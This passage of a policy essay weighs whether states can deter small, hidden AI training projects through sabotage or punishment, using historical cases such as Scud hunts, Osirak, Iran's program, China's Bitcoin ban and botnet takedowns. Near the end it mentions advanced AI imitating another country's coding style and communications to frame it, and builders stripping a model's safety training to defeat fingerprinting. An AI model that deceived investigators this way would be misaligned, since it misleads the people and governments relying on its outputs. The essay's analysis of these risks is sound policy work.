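An attacker inside a network could also see what the chips were doing, which would reduce false alarms. Mistakes would do less harm, because an intruder that found only a hospital's scheduling software could leave without killing anyone. Suppose cyberattacks raised the chance of finding each of the 20 sites in the example from 50% to 80%. The chance of stopping the project that needs 10 sites would rise from 25% to 97%, but the chance of destroying all 20 would still be about 0.14%. Better hacking could therefore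 restore much of the threat to a big training run divided among many sites, but very little of the threat to a small run that any one site could complete.

The tests may overstate what an attacker could do. Thesis9 reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards, but a government would presumably do the same. The network simulated an ordinary company's, and a secret AI project might be much more careful. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 39% on hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model solved none in the most difficult class.

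Defenders also have AI, but in September 2026 a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that they can't yet use it as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Still, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, and nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. In November the NCSC's head said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. Attackers may have the advantage for now, but it would be risky to base a long-term policy on it. A group on the verge of superintelligence might also have a better AI guarding its network than its attackers have for breaking in.

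The same skills would spread to other attackers. In 2025, openly available models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones in cyberattacks. AISI found in July 2026 that this gap had narrowed, though it couldn't say whether open models would match the latest jumps in ability. Criminals and small states could use open models to steal the weights or methods that a new project needs, so the skills used to shut down small projects could also lead to more of them.

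Deleting a project's files leaves its chips intact, and the owner can restore the files from an offline backup. Attacks that physically damage hardware can also fall short. Abecassis says that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. He expects an attack on scattered AI hardware to have similar trouble because the machines would differ and separate organizations would run them. Some owners would notice and switch off the power before the attack reached everyone.

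Delaney suggests a subtler kind of sabotage. A state could insert hidden flaws into a rival's model, or merely claim to have done so, and the rival might not dare to use the model for military purposes. The bluff would require no access to the project. It would work best on a cautious government that planned to rely on its AI in a war, and worst on a builder who never heard the claim or didn't care about it.

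An attacker would also have to break into thousands of harmless foreign networks to find one dangerous project. The governments of the countries affected might see the break-ins as preparation for war, especially if some of the networks belonged to hospitals or power companies.

The smallest dangerous AI projects could be among the hardest to hack. Disconnecting from outside networks may be the best protection against hacking, and a thousand chips in one building can train without any outside connection. A training run spread over the internet has to stay connected because its machines exchange data throughout the run.

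## What happened when states hunted small or hidden targets?

The case against threatening small targets has so far relied on made-up probabilities. But states have often tried to destroy small, mobile or hidden targets, and investigators sometimes checked the results afterward. None of these targets was an AI project, but the attackers faced many of the problems they would face in sabotaging a small one.

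### Scud launchers in the Iraqi desert

In January 1991, soon after a US-led coalition began bombing Iraq, Iraq started firing Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The missiles were too inaccurate to matter much militarily. But Arab governments might have left the coalition if Israel had retaliated, so coalition commanders came under heavy pressure to stop the launches.

Iraq had 28 launch positions at fixed sites in its western desert. The coalition knew where they were and bombed them at the start of the war, but Iraq never used them. It fired all its missiles from trucks, of which it had about 36 by postwar estimates. It hid the trucks in culverts and under bridges and brought them out to launch.

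Kipphut (2003), in *Crossbow and Gulf War Counter-Scud Efforts*, counts 1,460 coalition strikes on Scud-related targets. Only 15% of them, about 220, targeted launchers in the open, and most of the rest targeted fixed sites, factories and possible hiding places. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* counts 2,493 sorties, which may include patrols that found no launcher and bombed something else.

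Pilots and commandos reported destroying about 100 launchers, nearly three times the 36 that Iraq probably had. Kipphut found no technical evidence that they destroyed even one. In its postwar survey, quoted in the RAND study *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets* (Rosenau, 2001), the Pentagon allowed that "a few" of the reported kills might have been real. UN inspectors later found between 10 and 19 launchers, depending on whether loose components count. Nobody had a reliable count before the war, so subtracting the inspectors' figure from 36 doesn't show how many the coalition hit.

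The main problem was time. Soviet crews took up to 90 minutes to set up and fire a Scud, but Iraqi crews had cut this to less than half an hour. When British commandos on the ground spotted a launcher, bombs took 50 minutes or more to arrive. Pilots saw launchers themselves on 42 occasions but could release weapons on only eight of those occasions. A launcher looked much like any other truck on their sensors, and Iraq had also put out realistic decoys.

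The hunt may still have slowed the launches. Iraq fired 4.7 missiles a day in the first week and 1.5 a day after that, though the rate rose again in the last week of the war. Rosenau doubts that the commandos caused the drop. They searched only the west, from which Iraq fired at Israel, yet after the first week Iraq fired at the Arab states from the south at about the same rate. Aircraft patrolled both areas, so they could have contributed to the drop. The hunt also helped persuade Israel to stay out of the war, which was its political purpose.

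An attacker hunting a small AI cluster would have more time than the forces that hunted Scud launchers, but much less evidence of its location. A Scud launch produced a fireball that a soldier could see from 30 miles away, and a training run produces nothing like that. The launcher could leave within minutes, whereas a cluster of a thousand chips might stay in one building for a month.

Better sensors don't seem to have solved the problem. *Square Peg in a Round Hole* (secretaryrofdefenserock, 2026), a pseudonymous essay on air power, notes that NATO claimed to have destroyed about a third of Serbia's armor in Kosovo in 1999, but its analysts later found fewer than 20 wrecked tanks. The essay also cites a Washington Post report that the CIA thought Iran still had about 75% of its mobile launchers after weeks of American and Israeli bombing in 2026. Outsiders don't know how much of that bombing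 was aimed at launchers, so the figure is weaker evidence than the Scud results.

### How little had to get through

The same RAND study describes an earlier campaign that is closer to the problem of sabotaging AI that needs little compute. From 1966 to 1972, American commandos crossed into Laos to find trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route to the south, and call in air strikes. After October 1968, American aircraft flew about 450 sorties a day against the trail.

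By one estimate, North Vietnam needed to get only about 15 trucks a day through to supply its forces in the south. Estimates of the supplies those forces needed range from 15 to 60 tons a day, compared with 13,700 tons a day for the American army in Vietnam in 1968. Rosenau considers it almost certain that at least 15 trucks a day would get through, no matter how many strikes there were.

The Americans forced North Vietnam to put 25,000 men on guard duty, and in 1971 they briefly stopped all traffic. But North Vietnam needed so few supplies that it could lose most of its trucks and keep fighting. Similarly, a developer with 20 small clusters, any one of which could finish the training run, could lose 19 and still finish it.

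### The al-Shifa factory

On August 20, 1998, two weeks after al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. The United States had no trouble finding or hitting its target, but what the factory made is disputed.

The United States said that al-Shifa stored or produced chemical weapons. According to Human Rights Watch, this claim relied on intercepted communications and a soil sample said to contain Empta, an ingredient of the nerve agent VX. American officials said in Mabrey's CBS News report, *Sudan Plant*, that they had no doubt. But within days, Democracy Now!'s *Empta* reported that experts disputed officials' claims about the chemical and that the State Department had given several different reasons for the strike.

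Rouhi (1999) points out in *Analytical credibility* that officials released almost no details of the analysis. The soil was supposedly collected two months before the attack, and a laboratory tested it a month later. As Human Rights Watch objected at the time, the sample showed at best that Empta had been there months earlier. According to the Wikipedia article *Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory*, the German ambassador told his government on the day of the strike that the plant mainly made ordinary medicines such as antibiotics and malaria drugs.

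Jamal al-Fadl, a former al-Qaeda member, later gave court testimony that The New York Review of Books describes as partial but striking support for the claim that al-Qaeda was involved in making chemical weapons in Khartoum. But al-Qaeda could have made them somewhere in the city other than al-Shifa. An independent soil test or an inspection of the ruins might have helped, but the United States refused the soil test and rejected Sudan's request for a UN investigation.

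One case can't establish how often intelligence services make such mistakes, but al-Shifa shows that an attacker can destroy the building it aimed at and still leave people unsure, decades later, whether it was the right target. In that case, the attacker even had a physical sample as evidence. Making nerve agents can leave unusual chemicals in the ground, whereas dangerous and harmless AI projects use the same chips and give off the same heat.

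### Osirak and the program that followed

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor in Iraq that had not yet started operating. The attack took less than two minutes and no Israelis died. Former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak later estimated that it had delayed Iraq's nuclear program by as much as 15 years.

Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that the strike caused much delay. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. Estimates of its possible output ranged from about 1 kilogram a year (the CIA's) to 8 (Israel's). Even an advanced bomb design needs about 5 kilograms. Iraq would also have had to hide the work from French technicians at the site and from inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. Collecting enough plutonium for one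 bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. If France had noticed, it could have cut off the fuel.

After the raid on Osirak, Saddam Hussein released Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from prison and told him to build a weapon in secret. Reiter reports that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was out of use while the weapons work continued elsewhere. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their buildings.

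Some of that growth might have happened without the attack, since by Reiter's own account Saddam had already ordered his scientists in 1979 to build a bomb. Reiter's strongest opponent, Jeremy Tamsett, argues that the raid worked, since Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. Having lost the reactor, Iraq had to enrich uranium instead, which proved slow and difficult. Reiter replies that inspections would have stopped Iraq from using the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb, and that by 1991 Iraq still had not solved other problems of bomb design.

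Using newer Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack on Osirak forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, but also led it to start a secret nuclear weapons program. A decade later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon.

All of them could be partly right, because the same attack could slow the technical work and strengthen the desire for a bomb. There is less dispute that the program became more secret after the attack. Osirak had been a single large site under regular inspection, and the program that followed was hidden. Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a research summary, warns that pushing a program underground can also give the attacker a false sense of security.

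Osirak is a fairly close comparison for a government that now has one large AI data center. It suggests that a successful strike could lead the government to use smaller sites next time. Iraq had to take up a more difficult technology, but this government would give up little by switching if small sites are good enough.

### Iran's centrifuges and its missing uranium

Iran's enemies have attacked its nuclear program with malware and bombs. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, made centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while their operators saw normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 machines. Iran replaced them within months and kept enriching uranium.

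In June 2025, Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites for 12 days, and the United States joined on June 22. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, whose condition is unclear.

The uranium itself was harder to deal with. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that when the bombing began, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far from the 90% considered weapons-grade. PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* quotes the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, as saying this could be enough for up to 10 bombs. The whole stock would weigh about 650 kilograms, less than a small car, if stored as the gas compound that centrifuges use.

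Before the first American and Israeli attack, inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of Iran's enriched uranium. In June 2026, after a second campaign that began on February 28, the IAEA could not report the stockpile's size, composition or whereabouts. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi told the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026) that the agency believed the uranium was still at Iran's nuclear sites. The IAEA had also seen regular traffic in satellite images of the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it.

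Even less is known about the surviving plant. Iran declared it to the IAEA on June 12, 2025, the day before Israel attacked, and inspectors have never been inside. In November 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant* quoted the agency as saying it didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

The attackers therefore destroyed most of the known equipment but lost much of their information about the rest. They had already lost some of it because Iran had kept inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops since February 2021. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will help states obtain inspections of one another's AI projects, but in early February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that past attacks and continuing threats made normal inspections impossible. That may have been an excuse.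 Still, the bombing resumed two days after the United States and Iran held indirect talks in Geneva on February 26, and a government in Iran's position could reasonably doubt that cooperating would keep it safe.

The strikes still helped the attackers, because Iran would have to enrich the uranium further for a standard weapon and had lost most of the declared plants that could do this. An AI developer whose checkpoint survived would be better off than Iran, because it would need only new chips.

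### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

China tried to get rid of Bitcoin miners, whose hardware is much more like an AI developer's. Miners earn new bitcoins by running specialized chips around the clock, which uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat. The Chinese government had advantages that no foreign attacker would have, including control of the police, the power companies and the courts.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China had about three-quarters of the world's Bitcoin mining power in September 2019 and 44% in May 2021, when the government began its crackdown. The estimate fell to zero in July and August, then rose to 22% in September and was 21% in January 2022. By October 2025, Hashrate Index, an industry data service, put China's share at about 14%.

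Cambridge's estimate of zero was almost certainly wrong, because its monitoring method failed when miners had the most reason to evade it. Cambridge located miners from the internet addresses they used to connect to mining pools, groups that share work and rewards, and a miner could appear to be abroad by connecting through a foreign server. Cambridge thought it likely that many miners had kept working in secret and after a while stopped hiding their location.

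The ban temporarily halved the Bitcoin network's computing power and drove most of the big Chinese operations to the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere. A government that only wanted to use less electricity could be fairly satisfied with that. But the network recovered by the end of 2021, because the miners had moved their machines or sold them to someone who turned them back on.

The Bitcoin mining that remained in China after the crackdown was large compared with a small AI project. If the global network drew roughly 10 gigawatts in late 2021, China's fifth drew 2 gigawatts, as much as 1,400 clusters that could each complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in a month. The network's computing power then grew about sixfold by October 2025, so China's 14% share represented more computation than its whole legal industry had done just before the crackdown, although newer chips did much of that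 work with less electricity.

Some of these miners may have survived because local officials tolerated them, and officials would presumably try harder to stop a project they thought could kill everyone. Miners also stay in business for years, which gives police more chances to notice them than a month-long training run would. A mining ban could succeed if police caught nearly every miner, but a policy against dangerous AI could fail if they missed one cluster.

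### Botnets that came back

A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. In October 2020, Microsoft obtained a US court order against the servers that controlled TrickBot, a botnet that had infected over a million machines and helped spread ransomware. US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, separately attacked the botnet around the same time.

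Microsoft first identified 69 TrickBot control servers and disabled 62 of them. The operators then set up 59 more, and Microsoft disabled 58. In total, Microsoft disabled 120 of 128 servers, or 94%. But by February 2021, the security company Check Point ranked TrickBot as the most common malicious software in the world.

Emotet, another botnet, took longer to return, about ten months. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over its servers, and in April they used that access to remove the software from infected computers. In November, researchers saw TrickBot installing a new version of Emotet on computers already infected with TrickBot. Emotet came back partly because TrickBot had recovered from the earlier operation against it.

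Control servers are cheap to rent, and the operators kept their programs and skills, so the takedowns are good evidence about replacement costs. They are weaker evidence about hidden training sites, because a botnet has to send instructions over the internet and its victims can examine the software, while a disconnected cluster has no control servers to seize.

### Which targets resemble a small AI project?

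The table compares the targets on the features that seem to have affected the results. The last row describes a 960-chip cluster, which could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in a month.

| Target | Size | Mobility | Cost of replacement | Who controlled the territory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scud launchers | About 36 trucks | Minutes to leave a launch site | Moderate; hard to import in wartime | Iraq |
| Al-Shifa | One factory | None | An ordinary factory | Sudan |
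| Osirak | One reactor | None | High; France declined to rebuild it | Iraq |
| Iran's enrichment program | A few large plants and a small stock of uranium | Plants fixed, uranium portable | High for both | Iran |
| Bitcoin mines in China | From a few machines to whole warehouses | Days or weeks | Low per machine | The government enforcing the ban |
| TrickBot and Emotet | Hundreds of servers, over a million infected computers | New servers within days | Very low | Many countries, some unwilling to arrest the operators |
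| A 960-chip cluster | Part of a building | Days or weeks | About $50 million, less if rented | The host government, friendly or hostile |

The cluster is much less mobile than a Scud launcher and costs far more than a botnet's servers. It is most like a Bitcoin mine in size, heat and ease of concealment, so the mining ban is probably the best guide to hunting for the hardware. The ban is also the case in which the enforcer had the most control over the territory being searched.

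Attackers did worst when the target was small and they didn't control the territory. The coalition had overwhelming air superiority over Iraq but no confirmed launcher kills. Large fixed targets were much easier to destroy, as Israel showed at Osirak and Iran showed with its drone strikes on Amazon's data centers in March 2026. This pattern fits the argument about small targets. But people remember and study dramatic failures, so we can't infer the average success rate from a few famous cases.

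The cases also don't test deterrence very directly. In most of them, one side was already attacking and the other already had the target. They show whether an attacker could carry out a threat, but not how many governments decided against a program because they feared an attack, since a program that never began would not be on the list.

### When a delay was enough

Some attackers needed only to delay their enemy. In late 1943, Allied aircraft photographed 96 large launch sites that Germany was building in northern France for its V-1 flying bomb. The Allies bombed them so heavily that Germany used no more than two. The Germans switched to small, camouflaged sites, and Allied bombing of these had little effect. In the summer of 1944, Germany launched an average of just over 80 V-1s a day.

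As secretaryrofdefenserock recounts, Kipphut still considers the first phase a qualified success because it delayed the attacks by an estimated three to six months. That gave the Allies time to land in Normandy before the bombardment began. General Eisenhower, who commanded the invasion, thought the landing might have been impossible if Germany had perfected the weapons six months earlier. Allied troops later ended the threat by capturing the launch sites.

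Microsoft wanted to keep TrickBot from disrupting the American election in November 2020, so its effort had some use even though the botnet recovered a few months later. If Tamsett is right about Osirak, Israel's strike also caused a useful delay, because war and inspections stopped Iraq's nuclear program after 1991.

These examples support Hendrycks and Khoja's view that sabotage can be worthwhile even if the target keeps trying. But the delay was valuable because a military campaign was going to come before it ran out. The Allies had an army ready to invade, and the Gulf War coalition defeated Iraq and forced it to accept inspectors.

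### The bottlenecks that remained

Hidden nuclear programs are the best evidence that secrecy doesn't guarantee success. Nine years after the Osirak strike, having employed thousands of people and spent billions of dollars, Iraq had one working centrifuge and a plan to build 1,000. Jafar expected all 1,000 to be ready in 1993 or 1994. The former weapons inspector David Albright estimated that Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995.

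Besides getting the uranium, Iraqi scientists had to design explosive lenses, which squeeze the core of a bomb evenly, and a device to start the chain reaction at the right moment. They also needed to make the weapon small enough for a plane or missile to carry and find somewhere to test it. Iraq obtained some of the equipment abroad, including centrifuge technology from West Germany, but hadn't solved all these problems by 1991.

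A government that attacks a nuclear program can destroy one component that is hard to build and expect its replacement to take years. It also has several chances to detect the program, because uranium mines, enrichment plants and nuclear tests are unusual.

For an AI project that needed only a thousand chips, discovering the method might be the only bottleneck as serious as these. It could be a big one, since a research group that lacked one essential idea could fail for as long as Iraq did.

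Once the method was known, anyone with a copy would no longer face the bottleneck. Iraq's nuclear program was different because a centrifuge plant can't be copied like a file, and each new bomb would have required more enriched uranium.

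## Can states threaten punishment instead?

A government that hides a small AI project still has ports, banks, armed forces and foreign trade that a rival could threaten. This would be deterrence by punishment, because carrying out the threat would hurt the government without stopping the project. Delaney mentions sanctions, export controls and proxy wars as ways to apply pressure outside AI. Punishment is attractive because the rival has to identify the government responsible but doesn't have to find the building that holds the chips.

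### How large the penalty has to be

The earlier condition for deterrence compared a builder's expected gain with its expected loss from sabotage. Suppose the rival adds a penalty P, and that it identifies the builder and carries out the threat with probability a. Deterrence now requires

sL + aP > (1 − s)G.

Suppose the prize G is 100, the loss L from successful sabotage is 1, and the chance s of successful sabotage is 25%. The expected gain is 75 and the expected loss from sabotage is 0.25, so aP has to be above about 75. If a is 0.5, P has to be about 150, which would be $1.5 trillion for a $1 trillion prize. In 2022 Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves and imposed many other sanctions, and Russia went on fighting in Ukraine.

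This assumes that the rival can still punish a builder who succeeds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes the opposite, that the winner of a race to AGI would dominate everyone else completely. The penalty would then apply only when sabotage had stopped the project:

s(L + aP) > (1 − s)G.

With the same numbers, P has to be about 600. The table shows how the answer changes under other assumptions.

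| Assumption | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| The builder can be punished whether or not it succeeds | 150 |
| Success brings a 50% chance of immunity | 240 |
| Success brings immunity, but the rival always identifies a builder it has sabotaged | 300 |
| Success brings immunity | 600 |
| Success brings immunity, and sabotage works only 1% of the time | 19,800 |

The last row is the most serious problem for replacing sabotage with punishment. If success brings immunity from punishment, the rival has to stop the project before it can punish anyone, so it again has to find small targets. It could punish as soon as it discovered the project, but a month-long training run leaves little time for that.

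*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), however, cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures protecting a nuclear deterrent. If he is right, a nuclear power could still threaten the winner.

### Why punishment could escalate

In his MIRI essay, Abecassis warns that if sabotage can only delay projects, MAIM would probably have to rely on punishment, which he considers far more dangerous than denial.

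One reason to agree with him is that a state attacking a data center can stop once the AI project has stopped. But if a government loses a port and continues its AI project, the attacker has to destroy something more valuable or admit that the threat has failed. The victim also has a new grievance and may still have its AI project.

Both sides might think they could win the resulting war. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is stronger. One rival may also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other has already hacked its systems.

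The target can make threats of its own. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative strategy in which the United States commits in advance to massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects. States may not believe such threats, either. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so American leaders might think the next one is a bluff.

Abecassis's warning applies mainly to military punishment. Sanctions are less likely to start a war than bombing a cluster in a foreign city, but the harm they do is unlikely to outweigh what a government expects to gain from superintelligence.

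### The American warnings of 2008

The United States has already threatened governments over weapons that somebody else might build or use. Terrorists have little territory or industry to bomb, so American officials threatened the states that might help them get a nuclear weapon. After North Korea's nuclear test in October 2006, President George W. Bush said he would hold the country "fully accountable" if it passed on nuclear weapons or material.

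In February 2008 Bush's national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, extended the warning to any state or group that helped terrorists obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. He said the United States would hold them fully accountable for such help, which included providing money, expertise or safe haven (Hadley 2008, *Remarks by the National Security Advisor, Stephen Hadley*).

Hadley repeated the warning in May to representatives of about 80 governments. Boese points out in *U.S. Issues Broad Threat to WMD Accomplices* that helping a group try to get a weapon was now enough to bring a response, even if the weapon was never used. The State Department wouldn't say whether that response could be nuclear. Gates (2008), then secretary of defense, repeated the policy in October in *Nuclear Weapons and Deterrence in the 21st Century* and said that the government was developing ways to trace nuclear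 material to its source, to "add teeth" to the threat.

A similar declaration about AI could hold governments responsible for every dangerous project on their soil, including private ones. But the nuclear warning could be aimed at a fairly short list of countries. According to the Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, a terrorist group can't get a bomb unless a state helps it or is negligent. The possible sources were the nine nuclear-armed states and 26 with weapons-grade material in civilian stocks. If a dangerous AI needed only a thousand chips, nearly every country could host a project.

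### What nuclear forensics can prove

These threats depend on identifying a terrorist group's supplier, and experts disagree about how well investigators could do it. Nuclear forensics means working out where material came from by analyzing its composition.

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press are optimistic about tracing attacks. Their 2013 paper in International Security, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, reports that investigators traced 73% of past high-casualty terrorist attacks to the perpetrators. The figure was 97% for attacks with at least moderate casualties on the soil of the United States or a major ally. Lieber and Press credit phone intercepts, informants and tips from allies more than laboratory work. They also think identifying a terrorist group's sponsor would be simple, because most groups have only one or two.

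Baxter (2015), in *The False Hope of Nuclear Forensics*, is more doubtful. He estimates that laboratories would need 21 to 90 days even under good conditions. In the major terrorist attacks he studied, from 1990 to 2004, governments responded with force after 22 days on average, and half responded within 12. The attackers were known in 85% of conventional attacks but in only 20 of 54 attacks with chemical, biological or radioactive materials. Governments responded to all of them anyway. This suggests that leaders may not wait for the evidence, though it doesn't mean that they attacked the wrong people, because Baxter counts arrests as well as military strikes.

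Laboratories also need samples for comparison. According to MIT Technology Review, American intelligence agencies concluded by ruling out the other known sources that uranium surrendered by Libya came from North Korea. Debra Decker, of Harvard's Belfer Center, considered why a state would catalogue its nuclear material if the catalogue could later incriminate it. Builders of secret AI would have the same reason not to register their models.

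Lieber and Press's high attribution rates come from attacks that killed many people and prompted huge investigations. A secret training run kills nobody, and the threat of punishment is meant to deter it before anyone dies. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts the rate in the same data at 40% for attacks that killed four people or fewer. Even that may be too high for a secret AI project, because investigators at least knew that those attacks had happened.

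### Identifying the maker of an AI system

If investigators obtained a copy of a suspicious model, they could compare it with known models using fingerprints that several research groups have developed. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a fingerprint based on comparing the computations inside models. The fingerprint still works after someone has trained the model further, removed some of its weights or merged it with another model.

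*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) presents a method for identifying the model that another was built from by comparing the words each is likely to produce. The paper tests it on five models that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by further training existing models on the output of its R1 model. The method ranked the correct starting model first in one case and second in the other four. Even a perfect match would have led investigators to Alibaba or Meta, which made the starting models, rather than to DeepSeek. A secret builder who started with a published model could be just as hard to identify.

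Shared training data can also mislead investigators. In the same tests, models trained separately on identical data looked more alike than models derived from a common ancestor. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes tracing a model's origin by how it refuses harmful requests, but this method is vulnerable to attacks that break the model's safety training, which the builder of a dangerous system might well remove anyway.

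Fingerprints would help most if someone stole a known company's model or if a system was already in use. To fingerprint a model still in training, investigators would have to get inside the project, where they could probably find better evidence, such as payroll records, chip purchases and messages between employees. Evidence found outside the project would be less reliable. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and communications, helping a builder frame that country.

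The risk of mistaken accusations also weakens the threat. If a country that builds nothing still has a probability q of being punished, complying reduces its expected penalty by only (a − q)P. With a at 0.5 and q at 0.2, the penalty in the first row of the table rises from 150 to about 250. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, one of the conditions set out by the strategist Thomas Schelling is that the target must believe it won't be punished if it complies.

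*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who gets unreliable evidence about which of several rivals attacked. If one rival becomes more aggressive, the others look less suspicious, so they become more aggressive too. Reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence, but detecting more attacks can weaken it if it is hard to identify who carried out the newly detected ones. For AI, this suggests that finding more traces of secret training may not help unless investigators can also tell who did it.

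### Governments that don't know about the project

Even perfect tracing wouldn't show whether a country's leaders had approved a project. In *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*, Levi (2008) thinks investigators would almost never be certain whether a government had authorized a transfer of nuclear material. *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* (2011) proposes avoiding this question with a "negligence doctrine", under which the United States would retaliate against any state that had failed to secure the material terrorists used.

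Levi thinks such threats would backfire against Russia and Pakistan. Both have more to fear from a terrorist bomb in their own capitals than from American retaliation for one in Washington. And if some of their nuclear material went missing, they might keep quiet to avoid blame, just when other countries most needed to know. He recommends promising not to punish governments that report a theft.

He makes an exception for North Korea, whose leaders might sell nuclear material deliberately. He would threaten to retaliate militarily on strong but imperfect evidence, whether or not the leaders had approved the transfer. The retaliation would not include nuclear weapons or regime change, so that the leaders would still have a reason to help recover anything else they had sold.

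Levi's objection to punishing negligence seems at least as strong for AI. A government knows it has nuclear material to guard, but it may not know that a private group is training a dangerous AI in a rented building. China couldn't find all its Bitcoin miners even when it tried. A threat might make a government search harder, but it would also give that government a reason to hide any project it found, or to take the project over.

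States would do better to promise help to governments that report a project, and to threaten only those that refuse to act after seeing the evidence. The main threat to private groups would then be their own country's police. This policy could work against a weak government that knowingly shelters a project, but the accuser would still have to find the project and reveal enough intelligence to convince others.

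Nuclear-armed hosts are much harder to deter with threats of punishment. Levi thinks it implausible that the United States would attack Russia over stolen nuclear material, and he expects economic or political penalties to have a much weaker effect. Boese quotes a former American official who said that "a declaratory policy you can't carry out is the worst thing imaginable." The United States and China are both nuclear powers and have much of the world's AI talent, so such threats would be least believable against two of the most likely hosts.

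### Threats to force inspections

A state could also use threats to make a rival admit inspectors. If Abecassis is right that the plan is circular, threatening to sabotage dangerous projects won't work, because the rival has little reason to believe the threat until inspectors can see which projects are dangerous.

The only solution Abecassis sees is to threaten things that aren't clearly part of a dangerous AI project. He says this seems unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail. He also says that anything learned through such coercion would need very careful checking.

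A state could make the threat easier to enforce by punishing the refusal of inspections, since everyone can see whether inspectors have been let in. Iraq is a partial precedent.

### Iraq before the 2003 invasion

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs under international inspection. Inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq kept them out for nearly four years. In September 2002, the United States' open threats of war got Iraq to agree to let them return. They then carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites in less than four months.

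But Iraq couldn't prove it had disarmed. It had destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 without inspectors present and without complete records. In January 2003 Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Security Council that an Iraqi air force document left about 6,500 chemical bombs unaccounted for. In March he asked for several more months, and the head of the IAEA reported no evidence of a revived nuclear program. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

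The American-led search that followed found no stockpiles. Its final report, the Duelfer report, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Saddam Hussein had added to the suspicion by obstructing inspectors for years, partly because he wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons. He also had reason to doubt that cooperation would save him, because removing him had been official American policy since 1998.

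Hadley later defended the war in a speech published by the Washington Institute. He said Iraq had made the wrong choice through twelve years and seventeen Security Council resolutions, and that the alternative to war was a greater threat in the future.

An inspection that finds nothing does little to reassure a government that already expects cheating. Suppose a government is 90% sure that a rival has a hidden program, and thinks inspectors have a 30% chance of finding it if it exists. After they find nothing, it should still be 86% sure. Small AI projects would make this worse because inspectors would be less likely to find them.

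It would also be hard to account for every chip. A country that had bought a million AI chips and could account for 99.9% of them would be missing 1,000, enough to complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in a month. Chips break, companies resell them and clerks make mistakes, so an innocent country could easily have a gap of that size. A government that had deleted a dangerous model would also have no way to show that nobody had kept a copy, whereas in early 2003 Iraq was able to dig up fragments of bombs it said it had destroyed, which inspectors could count.

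## Can states control chips, researchers and ideas?

A government that can't find a small AI project or punish the people behind it might still be able to keep it from starting. Even a small project needs chips, a method and people who can make the method work. States have tried to restrict similar inputs before, mostly to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, with mixed results.

### How chip controls would work

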